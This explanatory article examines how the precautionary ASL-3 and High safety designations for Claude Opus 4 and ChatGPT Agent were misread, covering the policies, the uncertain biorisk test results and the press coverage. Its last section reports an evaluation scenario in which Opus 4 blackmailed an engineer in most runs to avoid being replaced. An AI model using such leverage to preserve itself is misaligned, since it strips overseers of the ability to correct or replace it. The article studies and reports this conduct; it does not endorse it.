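# How precautionary AI safety designations were misread as proof of weapons capability and as marketing

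## What does it mean to put an AI model under precautionary safeguards?

A precautionary designation is a developer's decision to apply stricter safeguards to an AI model because the developer cannot show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic and OpenAI both made prominent decisions of this kind in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code for its user, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies worried that their model might help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

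Neither company said it had found that ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 said the company had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the level that calls for ASL-3, and described the stricter safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". Some readers still took the label as a finding about the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* referred to the model "reaching ASL-3" one sentence before giving Anthropic's caveat. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) included a "might" in its first sentence but not in its headline. Reading a designation as proof means taking it to show that the model has the dangerous capability. Critics of the companies preferred to read the designations as marketing, in the form of advertising or lobbying. Judging either reading requires some knowledge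 of the rules the companies were following.

### Thresholds and safeguards

Developers test a new model before release and describe the tests and safeguards in a system card, a report published with the model. Some of the tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Testers look for uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other tools, such as internet search. The tasks that matter are long ones with many steps, where an amateur would normally get stuck. Whether the model can recite a dangerous fact matters less, since a library may hold the same fact. Anthropic said in its May announcement that the new protections did not aim to stop the model from giving, for instance, the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

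A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The developer sets this level in advance. A safeguards standard is the set of protections against misuse and theft that the policy attaches to that threshold. ASL-3 is a safeguards standard, so it describes the company's protections rather than the model's abilities, although people also use the name loosely for the models that need it.

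In practice, ASL-3 meant two kinds of work for Anthropic. To prevent misuse, the company used classifiers (separate AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs) to block a narrow range of material on CBRN weapons, and paid outsiders to look for ways around them. To prevent theft, it put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The baseline standard, ASL-2, already included training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to protect against more capable attackers, but not those with the resources of a state.

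### Anthropic's decision rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, contains the rule that governed Claude Opus 4. Its CBRN-3 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it. Anthropic imagines attackers who have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. It compares what they could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. In footnotes, the company concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold.

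Anthropic first checks whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A model meets this standard if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, has increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in how people fine-tune and prompt the model have accumulated. If neither is true, Anthropic need not test further.

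If a model meets one of them, Anthropic must try to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. First, the company has to map the most likely routes to serious harm and argue that it has not left out an important one. Second, it has to run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Third, it has to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful help from the model. These researchers use versions without safety training, because an attacker might get past the refusals or steal the weights. Finally, the company has to forecast whether the results are likely to change before the next round of testing.

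Staff use all this to argue in a report that the model is sufficiently far from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether to accept the argument. If they accept it, the model stays under ASL-2. Otherwise, Anthropic commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It applies the ASL-3 safeguards and does a further assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4, the next standard up.

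The procedure never requires anyone to show that the model is dangerous. The argument for safety can fail because the model is over the threshold, but also because the tests were too easy, their results conflicted, or time ran out. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote to the rule, which allows for a "substantial period" in which the company applies the safeguards to models that are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold because it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. The glossary likewise defines ASL-3 as the standard for a model that "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate".

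Anthropic made part of its decision about Claude Opus 4 early. According to its longer report on the safeguards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company resolved after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed and expected to improve them through use. The test results still mattered. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Claude Opus 4 performed clearly better, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2. But a company that plans to be cautious before the results are in will apply the label on weaker evidence than one that waits. Anthropic also kept open the option of returning Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that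 it did not need the stronger protections.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as the latest version in December 2026, keeps the ASL-3 protections for a threshold much like CBRN-3 that now covers only chemical and biological weapons. For future capability levels, Anthropic no longer sets fixed lists of controls and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

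### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI's counterpart is its *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A higher threshold, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI may not release a High model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

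*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the definition of High leaves unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two careful assessors could therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether it is High.

OpenAI's procedure also differs from Anthropic's in how it handles doubt. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results along with other evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The framework does not present these as the only options, but it does not list the option of assuming that a model has crossed the threshold when the committee cannot tell. The closest provision is a promise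 to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross the threshold, even before a formal finding.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company decided to "treat" the launch as High and activate the safeguards, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI used almost the same words for the reasoning model in GPT-5. Anthropic was therefore applying a written default while OpenAI was exercising judgment, but a reader who saw either label faced much the same question about what it was based on.

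### Rule-out and rule-in tests

The type of test a developer uses limits what it can conclude. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is below a capability threshold. Such a test usually covers something an attacker would need but that would not be enough for an attack, such as knowledge of laboratory methods, so a high score does not show that the model has crossed the threshold. A high score on a rule-in test, which is harder, does show this. Anthropic noted that rule-in tests are much more complex to run, because they typically involve trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help.

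Some tests have one threshold for ruling a model out and another for ruling it in. For a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic set these at below 50% and above 80%, and scores in between called for more evaluation. Across the full range of tests, some of Claude Opus 4's results were reassuring and some were not.

Most of Anthropic's tests were designed to rule out dangerous capabilities, and the company prioritized them. This was sensible, since it first had to decide whether the baseline safeguards were enough. But the most worrying result these tests could produce was a failure to rule out a capability. A stronger finding would have required different and slower work.

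The difficulty continued into 2026, when Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results were not a strong argument that the risk was high. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a similar problem with a threshold unrelated to weapons, for models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. It said that this threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

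### Why the burden of proof falls on safety

Safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary still block some legitimate questions, use extra computing power and slow down staff. A company can loosen them later, but it cannot take back a weapon that its model has helped someone to build, and OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said it would not be acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before settling on safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that ChatGPT Agent gave novices the ability to build such a weapon, but who thought that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear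 and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence.

Let *p* be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the loss they would be expected to prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. The developer should act at any probability above 10% if the loss is ten times the cost, and at any probability above 0.1% if it is a thousand times the cost. A developer that fears a worse harm therefore needs less evidence before acting, and others can infer less from its decision about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

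### An invented example

Suppose a developer applies its precautionary label whenever it cannot put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold below 10%. This figure is invented, and neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's gives one. The developer tests two models and estimates a 15% chance that the first has crossed the threshold and a 95% chance that the second has. Both get the same label and safeguards.

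If the developer had twenty models like the first, each with a 15% chance of having crossed the capability threshold, and its estimates were sound, about three would have crossed it. With twenty like the second, at 95%, about nineteen would have. Someone who read the label as proof would be wrong about roughly seventeen models in the first group and one in the second, and couldn't tell from the label which group a model came from. The label would stay the same if new tests moved a model from 15% to 95%, and would change only if the estimate fell below 10%.

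The label is still informative because it separates these models from those the developer could clear. It means the chance that a model has the dangerous capability is somewhere between 10% and 100%. Readers have to look at the test results to narrow that range.

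## What had tests of Claude Opus 4 shown when it was released?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it published more than ten pages of results from biological tests. ASL-3 covered CBRN weapons in general, but outsiders could see detailed evidence only on biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results.

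The biological tests ranged from multiple-choice questions to a trial with human participants. Anthropic generally ran them on several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, including some without safety training. To be conservative, it gave its decision-makers every snapshot's scores, not just the finished model's.

### The planning trial

One test addressed the threshold directly by measuring whether people did better with the model than without it. Anthropic hired outside participants through the companies Sepal AI and Mercor. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Nobody received hints about how to use the tools. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against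 a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted group's score by the control group's to get the uplift, which was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4.

Anthropic had set two thresholds for this trial. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 passed, scoring within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided not to rely on this result, which it considered "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

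The graders also found critical failures in every participant's plan, with or without Claude. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) that the groups with Claude 4 models had made substantially fewer of these failures than the control group.

### How firm was the 2.53×?

Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for Opus 4. It did not explain in its account of the trial what the ± stands for. It could be the spread between individual participants, the standard error of the average, or a confidence interval.

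A crude calculation shows roughly how uncertain the uplift was. If the true average with Opus 4 was 50%, the bottom of its range, and the true control average was 38%, the top of its range, the uplift would be 50/38, or about 1.3×. At the opposite extremes, it would be 76/12, or about 6.3×. Both of Anthropic's thresholds fall within that range.

It also overstates the uncertainty, because the two averages are unlikely to both be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale to √((13/25)² + (13/63)²), or about 0.56, which gives a range of roughly 1.4× to 4.4×. If the ± instead describes the spread between individuals, the averages are more reliable, and with nine people in each group the range shrinks to roughly 2.1× to 3.0×. All of these ranges include 2.8×, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below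 that line, but only the crudest range includes 5×.

The result also depended heavily on a few people in the control group. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been 2.8×. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have lowered the average that much. The AI developer Reflection ran a similar 20-person trial of its own model, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that individual submissions can substantially affect group averages. Seventeen of the participants scored zero, so the whole difference between the groups came from the other three.

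Scores also depended on the grading rubric. The LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift as about 2.1×. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 put it at 1.53×, after Deloitte had updated the rubric. The two figures may come from different groups of participants, so the rubric may not explain all of the drop. But the drop is about twice as large as the gap between Opus 4's score and the 2.8× line.

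The 5× line may also have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not give the scale's upper limit, but if it was 100%, a group that wrote perfect plans would have reached only 4×.

Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but didn't define the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it meant the gain divided by the assisted group's score, which would be equivalent to 5×. If it meant the simple difference between the groups' scores, the assisted group would have needed to score 105%. So the trial could have helped to clear Opus 4, but perhaps no possible result could have shown that the model was dangerous.

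The evidence that Opus 4 helped at all is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped. The gap between 25% and 63% is about twice the combined error if the ± is a standard error, and larger relative to the error if it is the spread between individuals. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the RAND Corporation compared 15 teams planning biological attacks with and without a language model. It found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.64), but it was testing older models, from the summer of 2023. The same paper lists recruitment, realism and statistical power as known difficulties with such trials, and all three could have affected Anthropic's trial, which had groups of 8 to 10.

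Even so, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

### The virology tasks

Opus 4's results were more worrying on two long virology tasks, which Anthropic developed with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. The model works by itself through many steps, including designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols, and succeeds only if it completes every subtask accurately. Anthropic's thresholds were 50% for ruling a model out and 80% for ruling it in.

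Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task, above the rule-in line, and 0.72 on the other, between the rule-out and rule-in lines. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its concern, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed the capability threshold. It did not explain why a score above the rule-in line was not enough to conclude this.

The 0.83 gives only limited support to reading the designation as proof. Anthropic labelled this score "max of 5" and the other "pass@5", terms that normally mean a model had five attempts and got credit for its best. A novice might not know which of five answers was right. Anthropic made this argument about another of its biology tests, where Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but reached 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts counted. The company considered the average more faithful because an attacker could not check the answers.

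Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued for counting several attempts in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He reasoned that people can often try again in real life and easily pick the best output. He was writing about tests of AI research, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. A novice with five laboratory protocols has no similarly quick way to tell which one works. The improvement over earlier models also came mainly from the design part of the virology tasks, not the protocols.

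### Expert questioning and knowledge tests

The table compares both models' results with Anthropic's lines. "Ruled out" and "ruled in" refer to the capability that calls for ASL-3.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 55% | 83% |
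| Virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Expert level on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory biology) | Human level on all four parts | Close to human level on three | Human level or better on three |

Anthropic also used red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models, with and without safeguards. Anthropic asked for a detailed report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk, but set no pass mark.

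The experts found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. It performed poorly in other key parts and made critical errors that would have prevented many attackers from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before. These findings can both be true, because a model can help greatly with one step and be useless for the next. How dangerous the model is depends on whether a novice could find another way through the steps where the model does poorly, and the published summary does not cover this.

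On the 33 bioweapons knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten experts on 18. Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for this test and for the planning trial "absurd". The threshold for the questions does look high, because ASL-3 is about significant help for people with basic training, and a model might provide that without matching specialists with doctorates on four-fifths of the questions.

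SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, and its expert baseline comes from virologists answering questions in their own specialities. Opus 4 scored above that baseline, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning that the company could no longer learn much from it. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score on record was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. The test could still measure progress, but Anthropic could no longer use it, at the threshold it had chosen, to rule out concern about any of these models.

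### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2

Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial was well below 2.8×. Deloitte's experts found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and did not think its improvements were large enough to increase harm. It had also improved much less on the virology tasks.

But Sonnet 4's virology scores of 55% and 63.5% were both above the line for ruling a model out, and Anthropic's own scheme required more evaluation for scores in that range. The company wrote only that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in line, not that the test had cleared it. In its separate report on the safeguards, Anthropic made the stronger claim that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with the virology scores.

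The planning trial was not decisive either. It tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the finished model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. The ranges for the two models also overlap, at 31% to 53% for Sonnet 4 and 50% to 76% for Opus 4. By the same crude calculation, Sonnet 4's uplift could be as high as 53/12, or about 4.4×, well above the acceptable range.

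Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept pointing out Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, although this does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. He also complained that the company mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests it based its decision on.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found the same gap more systematically. It compared reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the three developers had specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic did publish a threshold for most individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating. They also noted that Anthropic gave no sample bioweapons knowledge question,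 so readers could not tell whether the questions required reasoning or only recall. The checklist did not cover the planning trial or the red-teaming.

The tests support Anthropic's view that Opus 4 was more capable than Sonnet 4 in most of the areas that mattered. They give less support for placing the two models at different safety levels. Someone who takes ASL-3 as proof that Opus 4 was dangerous may also take ASL-2 as proof that Sonnet 4 was safe, but the published case for Sonnet 4's safety was incomplete.

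### Do such tests measure the real risk?

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg published an analysis of how much the biological tests of eight AI developers revealed about whether an amateur could make a weapon. Anthropic had the most thorough set, with ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. As far as they knew, four of the eight developers had published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

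Ho and Berg argued that low scores on question-and-answer tests are reassuring, but high scores are ambiguous. Some questions are also unrealistic. One part of LAB-Bench asks the model to find errors that the test's designers have inserted into public protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg gave more weight to the Virology Capabilities Test because it is difficult and draws on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, but they were still wary of inferring uplift from it.

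Ho and Berg could say less about Anthropic's other tests because too few details were public. The company had not released the rubric for the planning trial, for example, or explained where the thresholds of 2.8× and 5× came from. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was justified, since details could help an attacker, but doubted that this explained all of it, because publishing the range of possible scores would have been harmless. Outsiders therefore mostly had to trust the developers, who have a reason to test or report too little, since a worrying result means extra work and restrictions. Ho and Berg suggested putting more trust in outside evaluators. American and British government institutes had tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, but Anthropic's system card does not give their findings.

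Sceptics of the idea that chatbots could help to make biological weapons have pointed to obstacles that written tests barely measure. An attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and manual skills that come from practice. Ho and Berg agreed that the tests largely missed these obstacles, but they were less sure that the obstacles were decisive, because virologists did not seem to rank manual skill far above other difficulties and many people already have access to laboratories.

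Anthropic admitted to similar doubts. It did not know how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge, or how uplift in a test would translate to the real world, which it estimated with a probabilistic model. It had funded longer studies of laboratory skills, but their results were not available when it had to decide.

Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because the tests were too limited to establish the danger or rule it out, and Anthropic's policy called for safeguards when the company could not rule it out.

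### What the evidence supported on release day

When Claude Opus 4 was released on 22 May 2025, tests had shown that it helped people write better plans than they could with the internet alone, and that it was more capable than Anthropic's earlier models on long virology tasks. The tests had not established that a novice could use it to make a weapon, because every plan in the trial had critical failures and the experts had found errors that would stop many attackers. But given the virology scores and the uncertainty around the 2.53× figure, the tests did not rule out that the model could be a significant help.

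Anthropic could have defended a different decision. It might have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 if it had treated 2.8× as a strict limit and given little weight to virology scores that counted the best of several attempts. If it had applied the 50% line strictly, it might have put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 as well. It was much more confident about ASL-4, the next level up, which concerns substantial help for state weapons programmes. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 for both models, partly because an outside expert found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 at helping specialists develop new biological threats.

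## How did the press report Claude Opus 4's safety level?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had activated ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. In a fictional test, the model had also tried to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. Many outlets covered both stories in one article and gave the safety level only a sentence or two. Some included Anthropic's caveat that it did not know whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. Others omitted it or gave the wrong reason for the protections.

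### TIME's exclusive

TIME published an exclusive that morning based on interviews with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* began with Kaplan's warning that current AI models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists" make biological weapons or start a pandemic. In the fourth paragraph, Kaplan said that someone could try to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

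According to the sixth paragraph, Anthropic was not certain that the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Kaplan then said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He added that Anthropic could go back to ASL-2 if further testing allowed it.

None of this was wrong, but the phrase "might be capable" in the first sentence is ambiguous. It can mean that a model has a dangerous ability that someone might use, or that nobody knows yet whether it has the ability. Anthropic said it did not know, but readers could not be sure of this until the sixth paragraph. The word "triggers" in the headline also suggested that a test result had set off the safeguards, although Anthropic had decided, before it had the results, to put them on its next most advanced model.

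Perrigo described ASL-3 itself more carefully than most reporters did. He wrote that its measures were appropriate for a system that could substantially increase a novice's ability to make such weapons, but he did not say that Opus 4 could do this.

### Reports that kept the uncertainty

NBC DFW, a Texas television station, carried a report from the business channel CNBC. The report stated clearly, in both its opening summary and its third paragraph, that Anthropic was taking precautions and had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark that would require tighter controls. It also said that Sonnet 4 did not need the controls. It did not mention the blackmail test.

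The Decoder, a technology site, also reported the launch accurately. Its article *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse* called ASL-3 "a precautionary move" and ended by noting that it was unclear whether the model strictly needed it. The article's only weak point was attributing the precaution to the model's "advanced knowledge of CBRN risks". Anthropic was more concerned about practical help over many steps than about knowledge.

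Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, explained the safeguards first and discussed the blackmail test under a separate heading, where she pointed out that Anthropic's engineers had introduced blackmail as a last resort in a scripted scenario. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* included the caveat in a much shorter report, but called ASL-3 Anthropic's "highest-tier" protocol. ASL-3 was the highest level Anthropic had activated, but its policy also has an ASL-4.

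Both of these reports were slightly too reassuring. Crouse wrote that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold, and RTTNews wrote that it had "not yet demonstrated a need" for such strict controls. Anthropic had said it did not know whether the model had passed. Crouse corrected the impression in the same sentence by adding that Anthropic could not rule the risk out. Her slip still shows that a reporter can turn an open question into a finding that a model has not passed a threshold, as well as a finding that it has.

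### From a set of safeguards to a grade

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* was mainly about the model's behaviour. On the safety level, Axios wrote that Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that it was "classifying it as a Level 3 on the company's four-point scale". According to Axios, this meant the model posed "significantly higher risk". The article contained no caveat.

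ASL-3 is a set of protections, but a grade of 3 out of 4 sounds like a measurement of the model. Axios also reported that Anthropic had added safety measures "as a result" of the classification, although the classification consisted of those measures.

The four-point scale was also misleading. Pastor's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* reprinted an older set of Anthropic's definitions with four entries, the last of which covers "ASL-4 and above" and leaves those levels undefined. A reader who assumes the scale ends at Level 4 will think that a Level 3 model is one step from the maximum.

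Axios gave the right general reason for the ranking, saying it was "largely about the model's capability to enable renegade production of nuclear and biological weapons". But it wrote as if that capability were established. Its mention of nuclear weapons also went beyond the public evidence, because Anthropic published results only from biological tests, including the planning trial and an exercise in evading the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. Crouse's first paragraph had a similar problem, since it named chemical and nuclear weapons but not biological ones.

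Axios also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI models are "not at that threshold yet". He was talking about models powerful enough to threaten humanity, for which he thought testing would not be enough. ASL-3 concerns a different threshold, but Axios mentioned only Amodei's, so a reader could easily have connected the two.

The American Bazaar wrote that Anthropic had classified Opus 4 as a "level three risk" and might move it to "risk level two". The Stack, a technology site, put both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at Level 3, although Anthropic had kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

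The Stack was one of the few outlets to look at the biological tests in detail. It correctly named bioweapons as the reason for the classification and reported that in the DNA exercise, every model could design sequences that either assembled properly or evaded screening, but none managed both. It concluded that the risks remained low, which a reader who took the safety level at face value would have found hard to reconcile with "significantly higher risk". The Stack also remarked that a cynic might wonder about the "marketing utility" of such warnings.

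### From a threshold to a finding

Anthropic's policy describes the capabilities that would put a model over the threshold. Some writers reported these as capabilities that Opus 4 had.

The day after the release, Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* that Anthropic was "proactively" launching the model under ASL-3. She cited a company spokesperson, which most articles about the blackmail test did not do. She also reported that Anthropic had confirmed the model did not need ASL-4.

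Her wording of the caveat was awkward, however. She wrote that Anthropic had not ruled out that Opus 4 "could meet the ASL-2 threshold", presumably meaning that the model might turn out to need only ASL-2. That was true, but her wording suggests that Anthropic thought the model was probably above that level. Anthropic had instead said that it had not ruled out that the model needed ASL-3.

In the next paragraph, Nolan wrote that models at this level have reached more dangerous thresholds and are "powerful enough to pose significant risks". Anyone who had just read that Opus 4 was at this level would conclude that this described it, but the description is false for a model that Anthropic placed there as a precaution. Nolan gave automating AI research as another example of such a risk, although Anthropic's reasons for applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 concerned weapons.

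Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) made the same mistake. It reported that Anthropic was raising its safeguards to levels "reserved for" AI systems that make catastrophic misuse much more likely, which implies that Opus 4 is such a system. Without the word "reserved", the sentence could have meant that Anthropic was using protections strong enough for such a system, which is closer to the truth.

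Specialists also made this mistake. *AI Safety Newsletter #56*, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risks, called Opus 4 the first Anthropic model "to meet its ASL-3 safety measure" and said the measure was for models that "pose substantial risk". But companies, rather than models, meet safety measures, and the designation did not establish that the risk was substantial. The newsletter's statement that Opus 4 had provided "a clear uplift" in trials was better supported.

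The newsletter mainly argued that Anthropic's rollback of several safety commitments before the release showed that voluntary rules were unreliable. That argument is stronger if the model is known to be dangerous, but critics can also object to a company loosening its commitments while it is unsure how dangerous its model is.

### Blackmail as the reason for ASL-3

The blackmail test was a separate matter from the safety level. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails. Some emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model, and others that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only accept its replacement or resort to blackmail.

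Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. Anthropic built the test scenario to force a dilemma, so the figure does not measure how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reported that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

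The test examined what the model might do against its developers' wishes, whereas ASL-3 concerns how much a model could help a person who wants to cause harm. Its classifiers look for material on CBRN weapons and would not be expected to block an email about an affair. The BBC also reported Anthropic's conclusion that the troubling behaviour did not amount to "a major new risk", which makes it unlikely that this behaviour was the reason for the company's strictest safeguards so far.

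Several outlets nevertheless gave blackmail as the reason for the ASL-3 release. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* said that the model's "concerning behavior" had led Anthropic to release it under ASL-3. The next paragraph quoted evidence against this claim, Anthropic's explanation that the deployment measures were meant to limit misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The BBC had quoted the same phrase in reporting Anthropic's conclusion that there was no major new risk.

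Pastor, writing for the technology site Xataka, described the blackmail test, compared the model to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and mistakenly said that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response". He then mentioned biological weapons as something Anthropic was "also" evaluating. Two paragraphs later, he quoted Kaplan's explanation to TIME that Anthropic wanted to err towards caution because it could not rule out the risk. A careful reader could have worked out the real reason for ASL-3 from that quote.

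Other reports suggested the connection without stating it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* began by saying that Anthropic was treating the model as "safety-critical after tests revealed some troubling behavior". "After" may refer only to the order of events, but most readers will take it to mean "because". The Decoder had explained the precaution correctly in its launch report, and this second article did say that the safeguards were about weapons. It also gave the result of the planning trial, calling it "just below the ASL-3 threshold", but the 2.8× line applied only to that trial and was not the capability threshold itself.

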